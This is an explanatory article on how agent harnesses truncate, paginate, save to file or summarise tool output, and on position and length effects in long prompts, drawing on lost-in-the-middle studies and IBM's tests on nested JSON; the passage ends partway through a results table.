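# How truncation, pagination and ordering of tool outputs affect what AI agents notice

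## How tool output reaches an AI agent, and where parts of it get lost

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model requests a tool, such as a web search, a database query or a shell command. Software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then requests another tool or gives its final answer. An agent working on code, logs or customer records learns about them only from its instructions and these results, and long results often do not arrive whole. The software between the tool and the model may cut them (truncation), deliver them in parts that the agent has to request one by one (pagination), or move them into a file. The order of what remains can also affect what the model does with it. The model may therefore answer without using a fact that the tool found, even though no step reported an error.

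Programmers call the software around the model the harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses for programming work, among them Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and define a harness as everything in an agent except the model. The smallest of the eleven has about 100 lines of code and the largest run to hundreds of thousands or more. All of them have to settle what text the model receives. (An "evaluation harness" is something else, a program that runs a whole agent against a set of test tasks.)

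### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a company has 300 open support tickets and asks an agent which of them reports lost data. Only one does, from a customer who exported a notebook and then found half of the notes gone. The ticket doesn't contain the words "lost" or "data", so a simple keyword search would miss it. The agent's `list_tickets` tool returns 50 tickets per call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex CLI, and most coding agents follow the same pattern. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's question. Software converts this text into tokens, which are numbers standing for short pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens in response. These form either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the first page of `list_tickets`. The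 model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt as text and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

Codex CLI sends the entire conversation again with every query, so the prompt grows with each tool result. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for a single query, including the model's own output. Bolin notes that an agent could use up this window by making hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

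The 300 tickets would not come close to that. If each ticket takes 600 characters, a page of 50 comes to 30,000 characters and all six pages to 180,000. That is about 45,000 tokens at four characters per token, a rough conversion that at least one harness uses for its own estimates, and some current models accept a million. Harnesses limit results anyway, because whatever enters the prompt takes up room and costs money for the rest of the task. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* illustrates the problem with an address book. A conventional program can check contacts one by one because computer memory is plentiful, but an agent that receives the whole book has to read it token by token and fills its limited context with contacts it does not need. Anthropic therefore advises tool builders to filter, paginate or truncate any result that could grow large. The limit usually applies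 to each result separately, so a harness can cut a result while most of the context window is empty.

### What the tool returns

The tickets arrive as JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Shortened to two tickets, a page looks like this:

```
{"tickets": [
  {"id": 1, "customer": {"name": "Ada", "plan": "team"}, "message": "Cannot log in since Monday"},
  {"id": 2, "customer": {"name": "Ben", "plan": "free"}, "message": "My invoice is blank"}],
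 "total": 300, "next_cursor": "page-2"}
```

Curly brackets enclose a record, which pairs keys with values. In the first ticket, for example, the key `id` has the value 1. Square brackets enclose a list. A value can itself be a record or a list, which programmers call nesting. The customer's name is in a record, inside a ticket, inside the list of tickets, inside the outermost record. A program can parse the text only if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket.

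JSON attaches no meaning to the order of keys, but the text has to put them in some order, and a tool normally uses the same one each time. In this tool's output, `total` and `next_cursor` always come last, which matters because the text is sometimes cut.

### Fitting the page to a limit

Suppose the harness allows 12,000 characters per result, and the ticket about the missing notes is number 37, which begins about 21,600 characters into the page.

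The crudest method is a prefix slice, which keeps the first 12,000 characters and drops the rest. The model receives about 20 tickets, the last of them cut off mid-sentence. It doesn't receive ticket 37, the closing brackets, without which the JSON is invalid, or `total` and `next_cursor`, the only signs that another 250 tickets exist. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, point out that such a slice deletes whatever the tool prints last, so with a fixed key order it deletes the same fields every time. In the agent they examined, the harness cut a third of all tool results this way. The langchain-core library, which is widely used for building agents, has a routine that keeps only the first 500 characters.

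A harness can instead keep the beginning and end of the output. If it keeps 6,000 characters from each, the model receives tickets 1 to 10, tickets 41 to 50 and the cursor, but not ticket 37. This is hardly better than a slice for a list of tickets, but it makes more sense for the output of a failed program, since the error message is often at the end. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code does this with long output from a failed shell command, keeping an excerpt of roughly 10,000 characters and giving the model no path to the rest.

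A structure-aware cut removes whole records or lines, keeps the format valid and reports what it removed. The model might receive 19 complete tickets, the cursor, and a note that the harness left out 31 of 50. Ticket 37 is still missing, but the note gives the model a reason to request it. Sehgal and colleagues found only one cutter of this type in the seven agent frameworks they examined, a component for shell output that drops whole lines and adds a notice. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management*, the manual of a small tool library, describes a partial version that adds a header with the result's original size.

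Pagination avoids cutting by returning less at a time. The agent copies the value of `next_cursor` into its next call to receive the following page. If the tool's author reduced the page to 15 tickets, each page would fit the limit, ticket 37 would arrive intact on page three, and the whole list would take 20 calls. Some tools let the agent request a range instead. When a file is too long, Claude Code's reading tool returns the first part, marks it as a partial view and explains how to request further lines. With either method, the agent sees the rest only if it requests it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, found no request for a second page in the logs of one piece of connecting software, but this finding did not hold in two other collections of logs.

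The harness can also save the full result to a file and show the model the file's location with a short preview. Claude Code does this for successful shell commands whose output exceeds roughly 30,000 characters. It also does this for oversized results from tools attached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, for which Anthropic sets a default limit of 25,000 tokens. Ticket 37 is still in the file, but the agent has to open the file to read it, and if it only searches the file for "data loss", it finds nothing.

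Finally, a model can summarise the output. "Customers report login problems, blank invoices and trouble with exports" is a fair account of the page, but it reduces ticket 37 to "trouble with exports". Harnesses mostly summarise the conversation so far, a step known as compaction. Seven of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied summarise older history once the prompt nears a threshold. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares thirteen coding agents and also describes cruder methods. SWE-agent keeps the first result and the last few and leaves out those between. OpenCode replaces tool outputs older than the latest 40,000 tokens with markers before it summarises anything. Only one of the thirteen, Google's Gemini CLI, runs an extra query to check its summary for lost information.

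Delegation has a similar effect. An agent in Claude Code can hand the ticket search to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. The main agent then receives only the subagent's final text, not the tickets. If the subagent mistook ticket 37 for an ordinary complaint about exports, the main agent has no information it could use to correct the mistake.

### Three kinds of loss

Ticket 37 can drop out of the answer in three different ways, and each calls for a different repair.

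Delivery loss happens when a tool produces information that never reaches the model. The prefix slice, which keeps only the first 12,000 characters, is a clear example. A better model would not help, because no model can read text that is not in its prompt. Fixing the loss requires changing the harness or the tool.

In a reading loss, the information reaches the model, but the model does not use it. Suppose the harness delivers all 50 tickets, and the agent names ticket 12, in which a customer has "lost" a password, instead of ticket 37, which was in the middle of the list. A more capable model might have caught ticket 37, and so might the same model with the tickets in a different order.

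Follow-up loss occurs when an agent could have requested information but did not. For example, if the relevant ticket is number 212, on the fifth page, the agent might receive the complete first page with its cursor, request no further pages, and report that no ticket mentions lost data. Information in a file the agent never opens is lost in the same way. A sentence in the tool's output or an instruction to go through every page may be enough to prevent this.

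Some losses are hard to classify. When a slice removes the cursor along with the last 30 tickets, the agent fails to request page two, but it seems right to count this as delivery loss because nothing in its prompt indicated that a second page existed. If a structure-aware cut instead leaves a note about 31 omitted tickets, the case becomes a possible follow-up loss, which is an improvement only if the agent acts on the note. Compaction is the hardest to classify because the ticket did reach the model, perhaps at the third query, but was gone from the prompt by the fortieth, when the model wrote its answer. Sehgal and colleagues treat the retention of earlier results as a separate stage at which loss can occur, and anyone who counts losses has to state which query the count refers to.

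### Why the answer and the log do not settle it

If an agent wrongly concludes that "No ticket reports lost data", its answer doesn't show whether the harness cut ticket 37, the model overlooked it, the agent stopped before page five or the tool had a fault. Until a recent version, Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" when it could not process a search pattern, even if the text existed, and an agent could easily take that for a real negative. A correct answer doesn't prove that everything arrived either. The agent might have learned of the lost data only from a second ticket, number 4, in which the same customer complained that nobody had answered the first one about the missing notes.

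In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) point out that when an agent operating a scientific simulator gives a wrong answer, one can rarely tell from the answer alone whether the agent computed a wrong value, never saw the right one, or saw it and still answered wrongly. They could separate these cases because their simulator gives identical output for identical input, so they could rerun every calculation and compare the results. Rerunning a query on a ticket database doesn't allow the same comparison, because by the next day customers have added tickets and staff have closed others.

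The obvious place to look is the run's log. If the log contains the text that the model received, and ticket 37 is in it, the case is a reading loss. If the ticket is absent, the log can't show where it was lost because, as Sehgal and colleagues point out, a log can't reveal losses that happened before the text reached it. The harness may have removed the ticket, it may have been on a later page, or the tool may never have returned it.

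The problem has already spoiled at least one experiment. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding harnesses, tested two limits on tool output, 100,000 bytes and 30,000 bytes, on twelve programming tasks. The stored records held only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could later establish whether the smaller limit had ever cut anything. The researchers withdrew their earlier reading of the trial and reported it as inconclusive. They recommend recording the original length of every tool output and every truncation. For the ticket agent, such a record would show that 12,000 of 30,000 characters were delivered, and so that a cut took place. Discovering that the cut removed ticket 37 would also require the full result, stored before the harness shortened it.

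## Position in a long prompt: the lost-in-the-middle experiment and its successors

Even if the harness delivers all 50 tickets on a page, the model can still miss ticket 37 because of where it is in the list. Researchers call it position bias when changing only the order of the input changes a model's answer. In the best-known form, "lost in the middle", a model uses facts in the middle of a long input less than facts near either end. The phrase comes from a 2023 paper whose figures describe the models of that year, though writers still quote them as if they applied to language models in general.

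### The 2023 experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and for which annotators had marked a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. For each question, the researchers built a prompt of 10, 20 or 30 passages, each at most 100 tokens long. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the rest were decoys that a search system had ranked as highly relevant but that did not contain it. The researchers then varied the position of the answering passage and counted a response as correct if it included one of the accepted answers. Since the order of the passages doesn't affect the right answer, a model that uses information equally well wherever it appears should score the same at every position.

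The models did not. With 20 passages, about 2,900 tokens in all, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Place of the answering passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

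The best-known curve, for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, is U-shaped, with higher accuracy when the answer is in the first passage than when it is in the last. Accuracy falls 22 percentage points as the answer moves from first place to tenth. With the answer in tenth place, the model scored below the 56.1% it got from memory with no passages.

The other rows, which receive less attention, show that the size of the effect already depended heavily on the model in 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it received the answering passage alone. Adding the 19 decoys lowered its score by 12.5 points even with the answer in the best place, and a bad position lowered it by up to 22 more. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 scored 76.1% with the passage alone and between 55.9% and 60.1% with the decoys, so the decoys lowered its score by at least 16 points and position changed it by only about 4.

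The U-shaped curve remained when Liu and colleagues shuffled the decoys and told the models that the order was random. They ran this test because search engines put the best result first, so a model might have learned to favor the top of a list. The curve also remained when they replaced the decoys with random Wikipedia passages, although every model scored higher. GPT-4, which they ran on only 500 questions because of the cost, did better than the other models but still had a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost the same curve with a 16,000-token context window as with a 4,000-token one.

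A second task required no comprehension. The model received a flat JSON object of 75, 140 or 300 pairs, in which every key and value was a random identifier, and had to return the value for one key. Real tool output is usually nested, which adds other difficulties. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at the worst position among 300 pairs. When the requested key appeared before the data as well as after it, the same model got everything right. Most language models process text in order, so if the requested key appears only at the end, the model processes all 300 pairs without any indication of which one matters. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions, where the difficulty is judging which passage is relevant.

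### The same test on newer models

Liu and colleagues also proposed that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs robustly should show that its accuracy differs little between the best and worst positions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to eight newer models. It kept the 20 documents and the five positions, numbered 0, 4, 9, 14 and 19, and used 500 questions in each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The models range from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

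Their measure is a single subtraction. If *e*(*k*) is the percentage of correct answers with the relevant document at position *k*, the gap is

Δ = max *e*(*k*) − min *e*(*k*),

taken over the five positions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in the 2023 table is 75.8 − 53.8 = 22.0 points. The 2026 gaps, in points, are much smaller:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
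| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Differences of a point or two are weak evidence of a position effect here. GPT-5.2's English gap of 2.1 points is about ten of the 500 questions. The gap is also the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so it comes out above zero even if position has no effect. If each position had its own 500 questions and a model had a 70% chance of answering each one correctly, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 5 points. Li and colleagues reused the same questions at all five positions, which shrinks the chance gap considerably but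 does not remove it. The shape of the curves is better evidence that some effect survives, since most of them are still higher at the ends than in the middle.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. In the table, most of the improvement comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Above that size, the average gap stays between 3.2 and 4.1 points, except for GPT-5.2's 2.2. DeepSeek-V4 does no better than Qwen3-8B, which is two hundred times smaller. Language matters about as much as size. DeepSeek-V4 has a gap of 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic.

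Some of the nine-tenths drop from GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22.0 to GPT-5.2's 2.1 may come from easier decoys rather than better models. Liu and colleagues used passages that a search system had returned as relevant, while Li and colleagues drew irrelevant documents at random, which makes the right one easier to spot. Li and colleagues ran no model from 2023 on the new test, so the exact effect of the easier decoys is unknown. They probably don't explain most of the drop, since random decoys did not flatten the curves of the older models.

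Position affected the newer models more when they had to choose between labelled options. Li and colleagues also moved the correct option from A through to D in a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by up to 56.9 points in English. GPT-5.2, which they prompted to reason step by step, varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese. Accuracy was generally highest when the correct option came first, and there was no U-shaped curve. A small gap on the document test therefore doesn't show that a model is unaffected by order in general.

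All the gaps in the table come from models that answered without a separate reasoning phase. Li and colleagues describe "thinking" models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias. Their evidence from the document test is that DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 scored more evenly across positions in thinking mode. They also examined 65 questions on which thinking improved V3.2's results. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and to pick out the most relevant document in 18, while the other 22 had no visible reason for the failure. This suggests that reasoning helps by making the model compare documents. It is not yet known whether other model families gain as much.

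### Structure or training?

Two explanations of the U compete. One derives it from the way the network is built, the other from what training rewards.

The structural explanation starts with how information moves through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In each layer, every position gathers information through a mechanism called attention and adds it to a copy of what the position held before, which is carried forward by a residual connection. A position can gather information only from itself and earlier positions, a restriction called causal masking. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so a fact can affect the answer only as far as it reaches that position.

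Four tokens and two layers are enough to see the consequence. Let each layer replace the content of a position with half a copy of its old content and half the plain average of all positions up to and including it. After one layer, the positions contain the original tokens in these proportions:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
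| Position 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Position 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |

So far the last position favours its own token and treats the three earlier ones alike. The second layer applies the same recipe to these mixtures: position 4 takes 5/8 of its own mixture and 1/8 of each of the others. Token 1 occurs in all four mixtures, so its share is

1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/6 + 5/8 × 1/8 ≈ 0.26.

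Token 4 occurs only in the last mixture, and its share is 5/8 × 5/8 ≈ 0.39. The influence of tokens 1 to 4 on the last position is 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. These shares form a U even though the network is untrained, and they would be the same for any tokens. The first token gains because every later position already contains some of it, and the last gains from being copied, while token 3 benefits little from either effect.

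Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, carries out this calculation for any number of tokens and layers. The plain average is a reasonable stand-in for attention in an untrained network, because random weights give a position no reason to prefer one earlier token to another. If one leaves out the copying and lets the input grow long, the influence of a token at a fraction *x* of the way through, after *H* layers, is

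(ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere. With two, it is ln(1/*x*), which is 4.6 for a token one hundredth of the way in and 0.7 for one at the midpoint. Copying then adds a spike at the end. Chowdhury compared the theory with an untrained 24-layer network, Qwen2-0.5B, by measuring how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 positions altered the final state. The predicted and measured rankings of the positions were almost identical (a correlation of 0.99). The U shape remained after training, and the ratio between the most and least influential positions rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

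The fixed half-and-half recipe fails in deeper networks. If the toy network has ten layers instead of two, the four influences become 0.87, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01, so almost everything the last position contains comes from the first token. Real models have dozens of layers and show no such collapse. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed recipe with measurements of how much each layer copies and how much it mixes in ten trained models. Prediction error was the average distance the predicted influence would have to shift along the input to match the measured influence, as a fraction of input length. The error was 0.60 for the half-and-half recipe and 0.09 for the measured mixture. The researchers also strengthened or weakened attention inside six models, and the influence of early and late tokens moved in the predicted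 direction in all 24 comparisons.

Chowdhury objects that this argument is partly circular, since the mixing strengths come from trained models and may already reflect the effects of training. The objection seems right about the origin of the bias, and the untrained network is cleaner evidence that structure alone can produce a U. The ten trained models are more useful for showing that the same forces still operate after training.

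Both theories describe how much a position influences the output, not how accurately the model answers. An untrained network can have a perfect U-shaped influence profile and still answer no questions. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection with performance to future work, but there is reason to think it is loose. One of their ten models, the base version of Qwen3-8B, has a clear U-shaped influence profile, yet the Qwen3-8B that Li and colleagues tested lost only 3.5 points in English between its best and worst positions. The versions and inputs differ, but it looks as if a model can have the structural bias and still find the document.

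The training explanation comes from Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*. They trained small networks from scratch, two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, on memory tests borrowed from psychology. Each test presented a list of 64 words. Networks that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning. Networks that had to recall only the last one to seven words did best on those nearest the end. When the researchers trained the GPT-2 networks on both tasks together, recall was U-shaped. On this account, networks learn the U-shaped pattern because predicting ordinary text requires both kinds of recall, since the next word usually depends on the last few sentences and occasionally on something much earlier.

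The same experiments also show that position bias depends on more than training demands. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, learned the whole-list task without favouring the beginning, while an older type of network that reads strictly left to right did favour it. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 with Flan-UL2, another two-directional model. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those it had trained on, but the U-shaped curve appeared on longer ones. The billion-parameter Llama recalled nearly everything after training on both tasks, so its curve was almost flat.

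*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position contributes to predicting the next word in four trained models, over windows of ten words. Scrambling the words hardly changed the profiles (correlations above 0.99), so the bias doesn't depend on the particular text. This result fits both accounts, because scrambling would have as little effect on a bias learned in training as on one caused by the architecture.

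To separate the accounts, one would have to vary training and structure independently in a language model of useful size, for example by training the same architecture on ordinary text and on text in which the needed information lies in the middle as often as at the ends. If the accuracy curve flattened, training demands would be the main cause, even if the influence profile stayed U-shaped; otherwise, structure would be. Salvatore and colleagues have done this for lists of 64 items, where the curve followed the training task within limits set by the architecture. The question matters for building agents because a bias that comes from training data may fade as developers train on longer and more varied material. The small gaps of 2026 are consistent with that.

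### Length without position

Moving a fact to the middle of a prompt can make it harder to use, and so can adding more text. The two effects are easy to confuse because a fact can only be deep in the middle of something long. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems, including school mathematics, exam questions and programming tasks, and checked separately whether the model could still recite the facts word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could do so for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on the same questions had dropped by 24.2%.

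The filler in that test consisted of essays, which might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell, by 48 points for Llama on the simple task of adding three numbers from a list. Next they moved the blank space to the front, so that the facts came directly before the question, which should be the best position. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B, another small model, up to 17. Finally they blocked attention to the filler, so that the models processed only the facts and the question, with a large distance between them. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task, so distraction and position cannot explain these losses.

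Larger models' scores mostly fell less. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o did not lose points on the additions, but lost 1 point on the exam questions and 7 on school mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. Anthropic's Claude was the exception, losing 67.6 points on the exam questions, though no more than 6 on any other task. The evidence that length alone worsens the performance of models of this class is therefore mixed, and stronger models have been released since.

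As a remedy, Du and colleagues also had the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the relevant facts.

Relevant text is harder to find when it shares no words with the question. Ticket 37, with its missing notes, is an example. The NoLiMa benchmark consists of 58 such pairs of text and question. *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 paper on helping models search long texts, quotes one of them. The text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Matching words doesn't help here, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and connect that to a sentence somewhere in a long book.

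Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended this test to inputs of 10,000 to a million characters, with the fact at the start, a third of the way in, two thirds of the way in or at the end. They also required the model to cite the lines that support its answer, because a model can answer correctly by luck. In a simpler test of their own, they hid two facts at random places in 10,000 characters (about 2,000 tokens) of unrelated sentences and asked a question that needed both. Every frontier model they tried gave the right answer and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time. This input was somewhat shorter than the 20 passages used in 2023, and at that length position can have had very little effect on these models' accuracy.

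When an answer depended on two facts, models often cited only part of the evidence. Their answers were also less faithful to the text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Using a collection of 609 news articles, the researchers compared prompts containing every needed article with prompts containing excerpts chosen by a similarity search. The search was far more reliable at finding one relevant excerpt than at finding all the excerpts a question required, and the researchers identify the search, rather than the model's reading, as the limiting factor. An excerpt the search misses is a delivery loss, which reordering the prompt cannot fix.

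### From 20 documents to an agent's prompt

The 2023 prompts held about 2,900 tokens. One page of 50 support tickets is more than twice as long, and an agent that has worked for an hour may have accumulated hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool output. The evidence on causes also comes from short inputs, with 64 words in the memory tests and at most 2,048 tokens in the measurements of influence. A gap of 2 points among 20 documents is therefore weak evidence about how much position matters in a prompt a hundred times longer.

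*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely written by an automated research system, tested a small model of the Llama 2 generation with an extended context window on prompts of about 166 documents and 28,000 tokens. The model answered 35.8% of the questions correctly, and 70.7% after five rounds of moving the documents that received the most attention to the end of the prompt. Directly correcting for position recovered only 37% of the difference between one round and five, so the repeated sorting seems to have done more than undo position bias. It would be rash to expect the same of a current model, but the result shows how much order can matter at ten times the length of the original test.

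An agent's prompt also differs in layout from the prompts Liu and colleagues tested. They put the question after the documents, whereas an agent normally has the user's request before the first tool result arrives. In the key-value test, giving the key both before and after the data removed the bias, so position may affect agents less than the 2023 curves suggest. However, a record's relative position changes as an agent's prompt grows. Ticket 37 is near the end when its page arrives but somewhere in the middle forty tool calls later, whatever order the tool used. Sorting important records to the end of a page therefore keeps them near the end of the prompt only for the next query or two. Instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool result shift position in the same way.

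Small gaps can also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent needs one fact from each of 40 tool results, and an unfavourable position makes it miss 2 in 100 that it would otherwise have used. If the misses are independent and the agent never rechecks a result, at least one extra miss occurs in 55% of runs, since 0.98 to the power of 40 is about 0.45. Real agents can run a search again or reopen a file, which a model in the 20-document test could not do, but they do so only if something in the task makes them suspect they have missed a fact.

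## Finding values in long nested JSON: IBM's tests of 15 models

The position tests described so far used prose passages or flat lists of random identifiers, but tool output more often consists of nested records that repeat the same keys. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), most of them at IBM, tested 15 models on such output in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* In the main tests, they put the entire result into the prompt, so a wrong answer there is a reading loss or a formatting mistake, not a delivery loss.

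### The questions

The results came from six web services covering hotels, hotel rooms, car rental, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their average length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters, roughly 6,000 to 19,000 tokens. The researchers wrote 50 question templates, each with a Python program that computes the right answer, and filled them in to get 1,298 questions of three types. A shortened version of the ticket list, with the number of seats each customer pays for, is enough to show the difference:

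```
{"tickets": [
  {"id": 1, "customer": {"name": "Ada", "plan": "team", "seats": 12}},
  {"id": 2, "customer": {"name": "Ben", "plan": "free", "seats": 1}},
  {"id": 3, "customer": {"name": "Cleo", "plan": "team", "seats": 5}}]}
```

| Type | Questions in the study | Example | Answer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 580 | Which plan is the customer of ticket 2 on? | free | Find one record and copy a value |
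| Filtering | 394 | Which tickets come from customers on the team plan? | 1, 3 | Check every record against a condition |
| Aggregation | 324 | How many seats do team-plan customers have in total? | 17 | Check every record, then calculate |

The hotel-room service supplied 352 of the 580 extractive questions, so the extraction scores largely reflect how well models handle hotel-room data. The templates also make the effective sample smaller than the number of questions, because a model that misunderstands one template gets about 26 questions wrong on average.

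### Length and position

Kate and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large, the two extremes, as the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. It also varied by 5% to 75% with the position of the record that held the answer. Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, an earlier paper from IBM, had already published the same percentages together with the scores behind them. The scores show that the percentages are relative, so that a fall from 72% to 6% counts as a drop of 91%. In percentage points the picture is somewhat different:

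| Model | Best and worst score over four lengths | Drop in points | Relative drop | Best and worst score over eight positions | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69, 64 | 5 | 7% | 65, 61 | 4 | 5% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 57, 39 | 18 | 30% | 47, 35 | 12 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74, 35 | 39 | 52% | 43, 35 | 8 | 19% |
| ToolACE-8B | 50, 15 | 35 | 70% | 21, 12 | 9 | 40% |
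| Mistral-large | 72, 6 | 66 | 91% | 26, 6 | 20 | 76% |

A model's score on short results did not predict its score on long ones. Llama-3.1-70B's best score was five points higher than GPT-4o's, but its worst was 29 points lower.

The researchers built the long results by merging records from several responses until they reached a token limit. In the length test, the answer was always in the first record and the question came after the data, so each added record also increased the distance between answer and question. In the position test, run at 80,000 tokens, every model did better with the answer in the eighth record than in the first, so the length test's arrangement was unfavourable. But position accounts for only part of the drop in scores. Mistral-large's best score across the eight positions tested at 80,000 tokens was still 46 points below its best score in the length test.

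The researchers call the preference for later records recency bias. The test covered records one to eight, but a result filled to a token limit may contain many more, so the eighth record isn't necessarily near the end. The test therefore can't show whether accuracy follows the U-shaped curve found in the 2023 experiment.

Some of the scores also reflect how well the models followed formatting instructions. Llama-3.1-8B mostly did worse on short results than on long ones, apparently because it wrapped its answers in unrequested JSON when the results were short.

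*LongFuncEval* also tested whether models could use a fact from much earlier in a conversation. For example, a user might ask for the weather at an office whose location came up 80,000 tokens before. The researchers took 100 conversations, placed the needed fact either in a user message or in a JSON tool result, and checked whether the model produced the correct tool call. Llama-3.1-70B was right at least 96% of the time at every length when the user had supplied the fact, but 38% of the time at 10,000 tokens and 19% at 80,000 when a tool had returned it.

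Small models showed the opposite pattern, at least in short conversations. Granite-3.1-8B got 82% right when the fact was in a tool result and 15% when it was in the user's words, but by 80,000 tokens both scores had fallen to 5% or less. The paper's abstract reports losses of 13% to 40% in long conversations, which seems inconsistent with Granite's 78-point drop. Agents depend heavily on old tool results, so this experiment is closer to how they work than a single question about a single result, but it included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

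### Reading the data or writing a program

In most of their tests, Kate and colleagues compared two ways of answering. The model either read the JSON and wrote the answer directly, or wrote a short Python function that the test software then ran on the result. For the question about seats, the function could be:

```
def answer(data):
    return str(sum(t["customer"]["seats"]
                   for t in data["tickets"]
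                   if t["customer"]["plan"] == "team"))
```

The same function works for three tickets or 300. The model has to work out only once where the plan and the seats are stored, and the computer then checks every record and does the adding. A model that answers directly has to do all of this itself.

These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for six of the 15 models, with the direct answer first and code second:

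| Model | Extractive | Filtering | Aggregation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.8, 65.3 | 41.9, 50.0 | 59.6, 72.2 | 70.0, 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.4, 72.6 | 44.4, 63.7 | 46.0, 74.1 | 65.8, 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.2, 84.8 | 41.6, 60.9 | 53.4, 79.3 | 64.9, 76.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90.3, 80.9 | 32.2, 64.0 | 61.1, 84.0 | 65.4, 76.5 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 30.9, 78.3 | 0.0, 60.4 | 58.3, 88.6 | 28.4, 75.4 |
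| Mixtral-8x22B | 81.9, 31.9 | 30.7, 23.1 | 41.7, 41.0 | 56.3, 31.5 |

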